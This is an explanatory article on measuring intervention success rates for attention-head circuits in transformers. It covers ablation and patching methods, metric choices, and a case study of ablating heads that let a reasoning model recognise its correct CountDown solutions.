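# Intervention success rate as evidence about attention-head circuits in transformers

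## What are attention heads, circuits and interventions?

Researchers use the intervention success rate to test claims about how a language model works internally. Such a claim is usually that a few of the model's attention heads, which are small units that move information between words, carry out some behaviour. To test it, a researcher switches those heads off, keeps only those heads, or swaps their outputs for others, and counts how often the model's answer changes as the claim predicts. The rate is that count divided by the number of eligible test cases. For example, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and found, in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, that switching off as few as three of its 576 heads could stop it from recognising its own correct answers.

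Research on attention-head circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations of a trained neural network. Much of the field's vocabulary for attention heads comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which compares the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

### How a head computes its output

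A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The layers change the vector at each token position only by adding to it. This vector is the running state, which most papers call the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the running state at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

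Only the heads move information from one position to another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model continues with "Rome". The running state at the position of "in" initially contains no information about the Colosseum, so some head has to bring that information there for the model to output "Rome". A head works as follows, where xᵢ is the running state at position i, and Q, K, V and O are four matrices the head learned in training.

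1. It computes a query qᵢ = Qxᵢ at the receiving position, and a key kⱼ = Kxⱼ and a value vⱼ = Vxⱼ at that position and every earlier one.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the key's length, and passes these scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. The weights Aᵢⱼ are the attention pattern.
3. It averages the values using those weights: rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ.
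4. It multiplies the result by O and adds Orᵢ to the running state at position i.

Suppose that each word is one token and that the scores at "in" are 3 for "Colosseum" and 0 for the other three tokens (the numbers are invented). Softmax gives "Colosseum" a weight of e³/(e³ + 3), about 0.87, and each of the others about 0.04, so "in" receives mostly the value vector of "Colosseum". Elhage and colleagues point out that the calculation splits into two separable parts. Q and K determine which positions the information comes from, while V and O determine what the information is and how it enters the running state.

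Actual code does not multiply each head's result by its own O. It stacks the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies that by a single large matrix, the output projection. The two procedures are equivalent, because one can cut the large matrix into blocks, one per head. For a layer with 16 heads, with the subscripts now numbering the heads at a single position:

[O₁ O₂ … O₁₆] · [r₁; r₂; …; r₁₆] = O₁r₁ + O₂r₂ + … + O₁₆r₁₆

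Each head contributes one term to a sum. If a researcher sets r₃ to zero, the term O₃r₃ disappears and the other fifteen terms stay unchanged, so it makes sense to speak of removing a single head.

To remove a single head's contribution, the researcher has to zero the head's output before the output projection. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's output after the projection, when every number in the slice already mixed contributions from all the layer's heads. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, the effects this method assigned to individual heads had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

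Removing a head's term from the sum is exact, but the effect of removing two heads together need not equal the sum of their separate effects. Later heads compute their queries, keys and values from the altered running state, the MLPs are non-linear, and a normalisation step before each layer rescales the whole state. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of this literature, Kadem and Zheng (2026) likewise note that formal criteria for explanations that assume independent components rely on an assumption that frequently fails in neural networks.

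### Behaviours and head circuits

In an experiment, a behaviour is a measurable pattern of outputs on a stated set of prompts. "Knowing where landmarks are" is too loose to test, but one could test whether the model gives the right city a higher logit than a particular wrong one on a list of prompts of the form "The [landmark] is in". For the Colosseum, the logit difference might be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

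Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) give the best-known worked example in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They study how GPT-2 small completes sentences that contain two names and repeat one of them. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They generated such sentences from 15 templates and tested the model on 100,000 of them. The correct name had a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of cases, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

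Wang and colleagues explain a behaviour like this by treating the model as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for the behaviour. Their circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, but only 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position, each of which they count as a node. A head circuit is a set of attention heads, sometimes with the connections between them, proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour.

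A circuit remains a proposal, and calling it a circuit does not mean it is complete. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest sufficient set of components. Lee and colleagues present their three heads as one necessary component of a possibly larger circuit. The evidence for a circuit is also limited by the prompts used to find it. A circuit found on "The [landmark] is in" might play no part when the same model answers a question about the Colosseum in the middle of a long conversation, and the original experiment could not show whether it does.

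### Switching heads off and swapping their outputs

Suppose one head carries the identity of the landmark to the last position of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Ablating that head means replacing its output with one of several alternatives that carry no information about the prompt.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, which removes everything the head contributed, including anything it adds regardless of the prompt. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components might rely on the head's average output as a constant. They also found the results noisy. Huang adds that the head's contribution was never exactly zero during training.

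Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. If the prompts all have the form "The [landmark] is in", the average keeps whatever they share, perhaps that a place name should come next, but loses which landmark was named. What the ablation removes therefore depends on the reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names because their task depends on one name occurring twice, and an average over the original sentences would have preserved that information.

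Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt, for instance "The Louvre is in". This output is realistic but is about the wrong landmark. The replacement removes evidence for "Rome" and may add evidence for "Paris", so it can change the model's answer as well as weaken it.

Resample ablation is one direction of a more general technique, activation patching, in which the researcher replaces a component's output in one run with its output from a run on a different prompt. For example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves a head's output, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved output in place of the head's own, and measures how much the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change. The researcher can also insert the Colosseum output into the Louvre run to see whether "Rome" appears. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions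 provide different evidence. Breaking the Colosseum answer is evidence that the model needed the head's original output there, whereas producing "Rome" in the Louvre run is evidence that the Colosseum output is enough to produce that answer.

The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast a prompt about the Louvre with "Il Colosseo è dentro", which keeps the landmark and changes the language. Patching from the Italian prompt would locate components that deal with Italian and English, and could miss the recall of the city altogether. With two prompts about the Colosseum, one ending in "the city of" and the other in "the country of", patching would locate the components that select which fact about the building to recall. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that interpretability results could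 also differ depending on the metric and how the prompt is corrupted.

Experiments also differ in how much of a head's output they change. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that copy an IP address or a domain name from a short record in the prompt. They ablated heads at every token position but patched them only at the last one. Their ablation would detect a head that acts at an earlier position, but their patching could miss it. Wang and colleagues also developed a narrower variant of patching, called path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. This makes it possible to distinguish a head's direct influence on the answer from influence that passes through another head.

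### Two meanings of "pruning"

Papers on attention heads often describe ablation as "pruning", a word that covers two opposite operations. Suppose a researcher has singled out three of a model's 576 heads. "Pruning the heads" can mean ablating those three, or it can mean pruning the model down to them by ablating the other 573.

The names "disabling test" and "keep-only test" avoid the ambiguity. In a disabling test, the researcher switches off the proposed heads and counts how often the behaviour stops. In a keep-only test, the researcher switches off everything outside the proposed set and counts how often the behaviour continues. Wang and colleagues use the keep-only operation to define a circuit's output as what the model produces after they ablate every node outside the circuit.

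"Everything" here covers only attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs, normalisation steps and embeddings alone in their experiments. A head circuit that passes this keep-only test therefore does so with all the model's MLPs still running. The MLPs help considerably, since GPT-2 small could no longer do the task when Wang and colleagues ablated all the MLPs after the first layer.

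### Why an attention pattern is not enough

An attention pattern alone doesn't show that the model uses a head to reach its answer. Suppose a head at "in" puts a weight of 0.87 on "Colosseum", and the model answers "Rome". In the formula, Q and K determine that weight, but the head's output also depends on the value vector and O. The value vector might contain nothing about the city, or O might write it into the running state in a form that no later component uses. Another head might also deliver the same information, in which case this one makes no difference to the answer.

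Kadem and Zheng describe how researchers came to distrust such readings. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that attention patterns very different from the learned ones could produce identical predictions. That same year, Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often had little effect, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes caused complete failure. Michel and colleagues ablated heads and found that those with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the important ones.

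A pattern is correlational evidence because it shows what accompanies the right answer. An intervention changes the head's contribution while keeping the prompt the same, so we can compare what the model does with and without the change. Kadir and colleagues compared these two kinds of evidence for the individual dimensions of a head's output. They ranked the dimensions by how much their activity revealed about the type of prompt, and again by how much removing them hurt the answer. The two rankings agreed on the most important dimension in only one of five models.

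Attention patterns can still help researchers choose which heads to test. Lee and colleagues studied a model that had to combine given numbers to reach a target. They picked out the 33 heads that put at least 10% of their attention on the target number when the model had just written a correct solution, but they had to ablate heads to learn whether the model needed any of the 33. Wang and colleagues first used path patching to find the heads that directly raised the right name's logit, then inspected those heads' attention patterns. For these heads, attention to a name correlated strongly (above 0.81) with how far the head's output favoured that name.

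An intervention effect is a fairly modest finding. Huang ranks claims about heads from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (one can read the information off the head's output), intervention effect, specific causal contribution, and mechanistic role. Showing that removing a head changes the answer establishes the third of these, and explaining what the head computes takes further experiments.

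### Heads that share keys and values

In many current models, heads don't each have their own Q, K, V and O as described so far. To generate each new token, a transformer has to reload the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens, which is slow. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads in a layer shares a single set of keys and values. In their largest test model, this cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average benchmark score went from 47.2 to 47.1. Most open-weight models now use grouped-query attention, according to *PeekKV* (2026).

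Qwen's model card for Qwen2.5-3B, the model Lee and colleagues started from, lists 36 layers, each with 16 query heads and 2 key/value heads. The figure of 576 heads therefore counts query heads (36 × 16), and every eight of them share one set of keys and values. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 32 layers for the 8B model, each with 32 attention heads and 8 key/value heads. *QK-Wanda* (2026) lists the same head counts for Llama-3.1-8B. That makes 1,024 heads, with every four sharing one set of keys and values.

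Ablating one head's output works as before in grouped-query models. Heads in a group keep their own queries and attention patterns, and *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026) notes that their contributions are still separate vectors just before the output projection. Kadir and colleagues write out the same sum over heads for these models. Interventions further upstream can affect more than one head. Deleting a query weight affects only one, as the analysis in *QK-Wanda* makes explicit, but deleting a key weight affects every head in the group. *Weight Patching* (2026), which transplants weights between models, therefore treats head-level slicing as more direct in the older Llama-2-13B, where each head has its own keys and values.

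Some researchers copy the shared weights once per head so that formulas written for separate heads still apply. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) does this for a small Qwen model with 14 query heads and two key/value heads per layer. The copies are identical, so they can't distinguish the heads that share them. For example, Lee and colleagues ranked their candidate heads by a score computed from each head's V and O. In Qwen2.5-3B, each group of eight heads shares the same V, so only O can make their scores differ.

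## How is an intervention success rate defined?

The intervention success rate is the share of eligible test cases in which the intervention changes the model's output as the hypothesis predicts:

success rate = successes / eligible cases

Suppose a researcher claims that a model needs three particular heads to answer a certain type of question. The researcher ablates these heads and tests the model on 50 questions it normally gets right. It gets 45 wrong, so the intervention success rate is 45/50, or 90%. Someone else could ablate the same heads and report a very different rate by including other questions or defining "wrong" differently.

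### Eligible cases

Researchers usually leave out prompts on which the model fails even without an intervention. If a model answers 80 of 100 prompts correctly and every wrong answer counts as a success, an intervention that does nothing scores 20% on all 100 prompts and 0% on the 80. Lee and colleagues tested 300 puzzles for which their model had originally found and accepted a correct solution. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early paper on the interchange test by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, also uses only examples that the network labels correctly.

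If the rate is calculated only on cases the model gets right, the claim covers only those cases. The language models in *A Implies B* (2024), a study of short logic puzzles, wrote correct proofs 70% to 86% of the time. A rate calculated on the correct cases would leave out up to 30% of the puzzles, which the models may handle differently.

Some filters remove cases that the measure can't score reliably. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) patched activations between pairs of prompts in a Qwen model and calculated how much of the difference between the two runs each patch restored. That calculation divides by the gap between the two runs' logit differences, so a pair with almost no gap can give a very large, meaningless score. Dropping such pairs left 229 of 256 in one task. This filter uses only runs without the intervention, so the eligible set is the same for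 every intervention tested.

Lee and colleagues' definition of success also depends on what the model does after the intervention. With the heads switched off, the model generates 100 tokens, in which it may try several combinations of the given numbers. The intervention succeeds if the model finds a correct solution within those 100 tokens but fails to accept it. The published wording doesn't make clear whether the rate includes puzzles for which the model finds no solution. If the ablated model still finds a solution to 200 of 300 puzzles and rejects all 200, the rate is 100% when only those 200 puzzles are eligible and 67% when all 300 are.

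The first reading counts only cases where the model finds a solution, because otherwise we can't see whether it would accept one. But this lets the intervention affect which cases count. If an ablation damaged the model's arithmetic so badly that it solved only five puzzles, and it rejected all five solutions, the ablation would also score 100%. Readers can detect this only if the paper reports how many cases remained eligible.

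### What counts as success

Suppose a researcher ablates some heads on the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A success could mean that the top token is no longer "Rome", that "Paris" now has a higher logit than "Rome", or that "Paris" is the top token. If the ablated model gives logits of 9 to "the", 7 to "Paris" and 6 to "Rome", the case is a success under the first two definitions but not the third.

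*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses the loosest of these rules. The model states its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, such as "Highly likely", and the "first token change rate" is the share of trials in which the intervention changes the top token. Any change counts, so this rate is at least as high as the share of trials with one particular change. It suits the claim that a component affects the output in some way. The claim that certain heads carry the landmark's identity is more specific, so swapping in their Louvre outputs should produce "Paris" rather than just any error.

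Longer outputs make scoring harder because the model can change its mind. Lee and colleagues noticed that their ablated model sometimes marked a correct solution as wrong and then, a little later, announced that it had found the solution after all. They call these cases partial successes. Suppose an intervention gives the following results on ten cases:

- In one case, the model rejects its correct solution and never accepts it.
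- In nine cases, the model rejects its correct solution but later accepts it.

The success rate is 10% (1/10) if only full successes count, 100% (10/10) if partial successes count equally, and 55% if each partial success gets half credit. The 100% figure supports the claim that the heads affect the model's first verdict, but it would be misleading as evidence that the model can no longer recognise a correct answer, since the model eventually did so in nine of the ten cases.

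The gap can be large in real data too. In one experiment on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, Lee and colleagues report 0.4% full success and 25% partial success. They plot the two separately in their main results, but an appendix that compares ways of choosing heads counts partial successes towards a "perfect" rate. The success rate also depends on output length, because a researcher who stops generation at token 100 records a full success even if the model would have corrected itself at token 120.

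An intervention can also produce output that the researcher can't score. If a puzzle's target number is 62, for example, Lee and colleagues expect each attempt to end in "(this works)" or "(not 62)". They classify outputs that don't follow this format as "out-of-range". Suppose an intervention on ten cases gives four successes, one failure and five malformed outputs. The rate is 90% if malformed outputs count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 80% if the researcher drops them. Dropping them hides that the intervention broke half of the outputs, which might mean it damaged the model generally. The safest option is to report malformed outputs as their own category and keep them in the denominator.

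### The disabling and keep-only tests

Let H be the proposed set of heads and n the number of eligible prompts, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The two rates are:

disabling rate of H = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[the behaviour is absent on prompt i when H is off]

keep-only rate of H = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[the behaviour is present on prompt i when every head outside H is off]

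"Off" here means whichever ablation the researcher chose, and both rates can change if the researcher switches from zeros to averages.

A disabling rate of 100% means that the model never showed the behaviour on the tested prompts while the heads in H were disabled. This doesn't show that each head in H mattered, or that H could produce the behaviour without the other heads. A keep-only rate of 100% means that the heads in H, together with everything else the researcher left running, were enough to produce the behaviour on every tested prompt. H may still include heads that contribute nothing. The two rates don't have to sum to any particular number, since they come from different interventions.

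Either test is easy to pass with a large enough set of heads. If the eligible prompts are those on which the intact model shows the behaviour, keeping every head gives a keep-only rate of 100% by definition. Few behaviours would remain if every head were removed. The rate is therefore informative only alongside the size of H. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest treating the two as a trade-off, in which recovering 80% of a model's performance with 1% of its components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

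In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) fine-tunes models so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections between components. His keep-only test replaces the activation for every connection outside the circuit with the one from a matched prompt that has a different correct answer. A case is a success if the correct token outranks a fixed list of alternatives. This is simple to score, but the model could pass while giving most of its probability to a word that isn't on the list. Senthil Kumar therefore also measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model, which is zero when their next-token probabilities match and grows as they differ.

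Researchers can also run both tests without counting successes. *A Implies B* gives a model a few rules and facts and asks for the truth value of one variable. Changing which variable the question asks about changes the first word of the correct proof. To test whether the model needs certain heads, the researchers patch in those heads' outputs from the changed prompt. To test whether a circuit is enough, they patch everything outside it. They score both tests by a rescaled logit difference between the two possible first words, so the score reflects partial shifts in the model's preference between them.

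### The interchange test

Disabling and keep-only tests show whether a behaviour stops or survives. An interchange test instead requires the hypothesis to predict a specific new answer for each case. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) credits the underlying operation, the interchange intervention, to 2020 and 2021 papers by Geiger and colleagues. It is the same as activation patching, but the researcher compares the result with the output of a small program, called the causal model, that represents the hypothesis.

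*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum in a particular place, and then adds the third. In an example test, the base prompt is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source prompt is 4 + 5 + 6.

1. Run the causal model on the source prompt. Its stored sum is 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the causal model on the base prompt, but replace its stored sum with 9. It outputs 9 + 3 = 12, which is the prediction.
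3. Run the network on the source prompt and save the activations in the place where the hypothesis locates the sum.
4. Run the network on the base prompt with those activations swapped in, and check whether it outputs 12.

The correct answers to the two prompts are 6 and 15, so an answer of 12 is hard to explain by saying that the swap did nothing or copied the whole source answer.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) ran a test of this type on GPT-2 small's name task. Wang and colleagues had proposed that some heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence, and that later heads use this signal to avoid copying that name. For example, the base could be "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the source could be the same text with the opening names reversed to "John and Mary". The right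 answer to both is "Mary". If the intervention transfers only the position signal from the source, the model should now avoid the base's first name, "Mary", and answer "John".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the causal model give the same answer. For m pairs of base and source prompts, it is:

interchange intervention accuracy = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[network's answer after swap j = causal model's answer after swap j]

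Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define the success rate over every ordered pair of possible inputs. A score of 100% means that the causal model is an exact abstraction of the network with respect to the variable tested, so a swap in one always has the same effect as the matching swap in the other. Real language models have far too many input pairs to try, so researchers sample them, and 100% then means that the causal model and the network agreed on every sampled pair.

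The same paper shows how this measure differs from ordinary accuracy. Its toy network computes logical AND correctly on all four possible inputs. The hypothesis is that one hidden unit carries the first input and another carries the second. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two units to swap, there are 32 possible swaps. The network matches the causal model on 26 of them, or 81.25%. A single training step on swapped activations raises this to 100% without changing the network's answers to the four ordinary inputs.

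However, 81.25% is less impressive than it looks, because the causal model predicts that the answer will stay the same in 24 of the 32 swaps. Swaps that had no effect would therefore score 75%. The causal model predicts a different answer in the other eight, which are the swaps that test the hypothesis, and working through the published weights shows that the network matches the prediction in only four of them (50%). *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* deals with this by separating "successful" pairs, in which the network matches the causal model, from "impactful" ones, in which the predicted answer changes. It reports intervention success rates only for interventions that change the output label.

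A low score can also result from intervening in the wrong place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built another AND network in which each of two hidden units mixes both inputs. On the base (false, true), swapping in the first unit's value from (true, true) should make the output true, but it stays false. Rotating the two hidden values by 20 degrees separates the inputs again, and when they did this before swapping, the network matched the causal model perfectly. The network represented the two inputs separately, but not in individual units. A test that swaps whole heads could fail for the same reason if several heads share the information. A false hypothesis can also get a high score.

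### Success rates and continuous measures

All of these rates count each case as either a success or a failure. A logit difference instead measures how far the intervention shifted the model's output, and the two kinds of measure can disagree about which intervention had the larger effect. Suppose that on each of ten prompts the right answer's logit is 4.0 higher than that of its only serious rival, and that an intervention succeeds if it makes the rival's logit higher.

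| | Margins after the intervention | Success rate | Mean drop in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention A | −0.1 on all ten prompts | 100% | 4.1 |
| Intervention B | +0.1 on nine prompts, −20 on one | 10% | 5.91 |

B's mean drop in logit difference is (9 × 3.9 + 24) / 10 = 5.91, which is larger than A's, even though A's success rate is ten times as high.

Neither number describes the results very well. The success rate treats −0.1 and +0.1 as opposite outcomes, though they correspond to probabilities of 47.5% and 52.5% for the right answer if only the two answers are possible. The mean depends heavily on one extreme case. B's median drop is 3.9, slightly below A's 4.1. The success rate also depends on how the model picks its answer. The rates in the table apply if it always gives the more probable one. If it picked between the two at random according to their probabilities, the expected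 success rates would be 52.5% for A and 52.8% for B, and the difference between them would almost disappear.

Makelov and colleagues report both kinds of measure. Their continuous one is the fractional logit difference decrease:

fractional decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before it)

A 100% decrease means the model no longer prefers the right name, and a larger decrease means it prefers the wrong one. Patching along one direction in an MLP layer decreased the preference by 46.7% on average but flipped only 4.2% of the predictions. Makelov and colleagues argue that the continuous measure is better here because several components often contribute to the same signal. A component that consistently removes half of the margin matters even if it never changes the answer alone, since three of them together would change it. That seems right for detecting effects,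 but a measured effect doesn't show that the model normally uses the component. Makelov and colleagues go on to argue that this direction works through a pathway that is usually inactive.

An average can also overstate how many predictions a patch flips. One of Makelov and colleagues' patches had an average decrease of 111.5% but flipped only 45.1% of predictions, although they interpret an average above 100% as a sign that the patch makes the model prefer the wrong name more often than not. A few large reversals could raise the average this much, as in intervention B.

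Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem with thresholds for individual heads. If removing each of three heads lowers a margin of 4.0 by 1.5, and the effects simply add up, then the right answer still scores highest after any one or two of them are removed. Removing the third takes the margin to −0.5 and would move a success rate from 0% to 100%, so whichever head the researcher removed last would appear to be solely responsible.

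The log-probability of the right answer is also continuous, but it barely moves when the model is already confident. With only two possible answers, cutting the logit difference from 8 to 4 lowers the log-probability by about 0.02, while cutting it from 4 to 0 lowers the log-probability by about 0.67. If a head raises the logits of all names equally, the log-probability of "Mary" also goes up, even though the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" stays the same.

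Plain probabilities are harder still to compare. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* found that in GPT-2 XL, the last token of a sentence's subject looked more important when effects were measured by probability than by logit difference. It also argues that probability can overlook components that work against the right answer, because they can barely lower that answer's probability if it is already close to zero.

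Logit difference can also mislead, because it can improve just because the wrong answer's logit fell. On a corrupted prompt, the model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely scrambles its output will bring the two logits closer together and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's logit or log-probability separately to rule this out.

They still prefer continuous measures for finding a circuit, because these capture small contributions. For confirming one, they think a count can be a good fit, since we often care about whether the model answers correctly. They also expect all the measures to agree at that stage. But if a proposed circuit gets a success rate of 100% with most margins just below zero, as with intervention A, the heads have only made the model score the two answers almost equally, and a slightly different set of prompts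 could give a much lower rate.

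## What happened when three heads were switched off in a model that checks its own answers?

Lee and colleagues studied how a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, detects when its result is correct. When they switched off three heads, their small model rejected nearly all the correct solutions it found. In a larger model they had to switch off 351 heads, and the model usually corrected itself a moment later.

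### The puzzle and the model

In a CountDown puzzle, the player must combine three or four numbers by basic arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. With 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, one solution is 40 × 14 / 20. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on these puzzles by reinforcement learning, following DeepSeek's recipe for its R1-Zero model. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its working between the right tags. Neither reward depended on how it judged its attempts along the way.

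Reinforcement learning often makes a model's outputs less varied. That helped here, because the model came to use a single format in which it lists its attempts and ends each with "(this works)" or "(not 28)". On the puzzle above, it wrote four wrong attempts and then the right one. A single token, "this" or "not", gives the verdict, and a program can find its position automatically.

Lee and colleagues also chose CountDown because the prompt contains the target, so the model only needs to compare the number it has just written with that target to check an attempt. They call this context-based verification, as opposed to prior-based verification, which relies on general knowledge. Only attention heads move information between positions, so at least one head must bring information about the target to the position where the model writes its verdict. It was therefore predictable that some heads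 would matter, but not which ones or how many.

### From 576 heads to 33

Lee first tried the idea informally in *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown* (2025), a working post that preceded the paper. Lee examined a puzzle with the numbers 11, 5 and 68 and the target 62, at the point where the model had just written 62. Several heads attended to earlier occurrences of 62. Lee picked 29 heads by eye and switched them off. The model still worked out that 68 − 11 + 5 is 62, but it marked the attempt as "not 62" and kept searching.

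For the paper, Lee and colleagues stopped choosing heads by eye and required each head to put at least 10% of its attention on the target. That left 33 heads, all but one in layer 22 or earlier. An earlier version of the paper reports 25 heads at the same threshold, but both versions end with the same three heads.

Lee and colleagues call these "previous-token heads", meaning heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Researchers usually use that name for heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one. Take the text "The target is 62. 68 − 11 + 5 = 62" and treat each number as one token. From the final "62", a previous-token head in the usual sense attends to the equals sign, while one of Lee and colleagues' heads attends to the first "62".

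### From 33 heads to three

To narrow down the 33, Lee and colleagues looked for the heads that feed the parts of the model that signal success. Each MLP in Qwen2.5-3B is a gated linear unit (GLU) with 11,008 neurons. Neuron i has two lists of input weights, gᵢ and uᵢ, and an output vector vᵢ. Given a running state x, it computes the activation

mᵢ = σ(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

and adds mᵢvᵢ to the running state. The function σ, called SiLU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones. Lee and colleagues found the relevant neurons in two steps.

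1. At each layer they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the running state whether the model has found a solution. The probes learned from 327,680 examples and were usually more than 90% accurate after the first few layers. Each one consists of two directions, one for "solved" and one for "not solved".
2. In each layer they picked the 50 output vectors most similar to each direction. This gave 3,600 of the model's 396,288 output vectors.

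Many of these vectors correspond to recognisable words. One "solved" vector lies closest to tokens such as "yes" and "exactly", and one "not solved" vector lies closest to Chinese and German words for "failed" and "not". Adding the "solved" direction to the running state could make the model accept a wrong answer. Given the numbers 3, 87 and 38 and a target of 46, it reached 52 and marked it as correct. Lee and colleagues show only three such examples, and in one the model soon resumed searching.

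They then scored each of the 33 heads by how strongly its weights would activate the "solved" neurons:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ σ(gᵢOV) · (uᵢOV)

Here O and V are the head's matrices and N is the number of neurons included. If a head puts all its attention on a position with running state x, it adds OVx to the receiving position, which changes the neuron's two inputs by gᵢOVx and uᵢOVx. The lists gᵢOV and uᵢOV therefore describe what the attended position would have to contain for the head to drive the neuron, and the score is high when the two lists agree. Suppose a running state has only two numbers and gᵢOV is (2, 0). The neuron contributes about 1.76 to the sum if uᵢOV is (1, 0), and about −1.76 if it is (−1, 0).

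The score uses only weights, so it needs no prompts. It leaves out Q and K, which determine where a head attends, so the 10% filter had to come first. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out interactions between heads and the effects of the layers between a head and a neuron. It isn't fully clear from the printed formula how they computed the score, because they describe OV as a vector although it is a matrix.

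Finally, they switched off one more head at a time, in ranked order, until the success rate was perfect. With N = 200, this took three heads: L17H14 (head 14 in layer 17), L17H11 and L17H10. Other values of N and other ranking methods gave different sets. Because the search stopped only when the rate reached its maximum, it would always end with a set that scored well on the puzzles it used. The paper doesn't mention confirming the result on a separate set of puzzles.

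The three heads may also not be fully separate, because heads in this model share keys and values in groups of eight. Under the standard numbering, heads 8 to 15 of each layer form one group, so L17H10, L17H11 and L17H14 would read the same value vectors and differ only in where they attend and how they write the result. If all three attend to the target number, they start from the same information about it.

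### The test

In the test on 300 solved puzzles, Lee and colleagues switched off heads by zeroing their O matrices, but only when the model was about to write a verdict. The heads worked normally at every other position, including during the arithmetic. This timing makes the test more specific, because if the heads had stayed off throughout, the model might have failed by miscalculating or losing track of which combinations it had tried.

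Lee and colleagues define the intervention success rate as "the percentage of times the model fails to validate its solution" despite having found one. It is unclear whether the denominator includes runs in which the model finds no solution within 100 tokens. The ablation probably prevents few solutions, since the heads stay on during the arithmetic, but the 100-token limit could exclude more. In one example from *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown*, the model finds the solution only on its eighth attempt, which probably takes more than 100 tokens because Qwen models split numbers into digits.

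For comparison, Lee and colleagues switched off randomly chosen heads. They averaged the results over five draws of 33 heads and, separately, five draws of three heads. This controls for the number of heads removed but not for their layer.

### What the trained model did

Lee and colleagues describe the success rate as near perfect both when all 33 heads were switched off and when only the three were. They report the rates, including those for the random draws, only as bars in a chart, so readers can estimate them but can't tell how many of the 300 puzzles were exceptions.

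They also write that the model without these heads continues its reasoning indefinitely, but a 100-token test can't show that. The sample output next to the chart doesn't show it either, because it may come from an earlier run in which Lee had switched off 29 heads. It contains the same attempts and verdicts as the output from that run in the working post.

Lee and colleagues found further evidence, beyond the success rate, that the heads matter to the verdict. They used a method called the logit lens, which converts the running state after each layer into token probabilities as though that layer were the last. When the intact model has reached a correct solution, words such as "SUCCESS", "yes" and "bingo" appear in the late layers, and "this" has an average probability of 0.98 at the end. With the heads off, the success words disappear and the final predictions closely resemble those that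 follow a wrong attempt. The ablation therefore changed both the output word and what the later layers computed about the attempt.

Removing the "solved" vectors from the MLPs had a weaker effect. The average probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to 0.70, so it was still the most likely token. (A figure caption gives 0.54, but a fuller chart in the appendix shows 0.54 one layer earlier and 0.70 at the last layer.) In the 300-puzzle test, Lee and colleagues zeroed 50 of these vectors in each layer from 18 to 36. The model accepted its own solutions more often after this than after the heads were removed.

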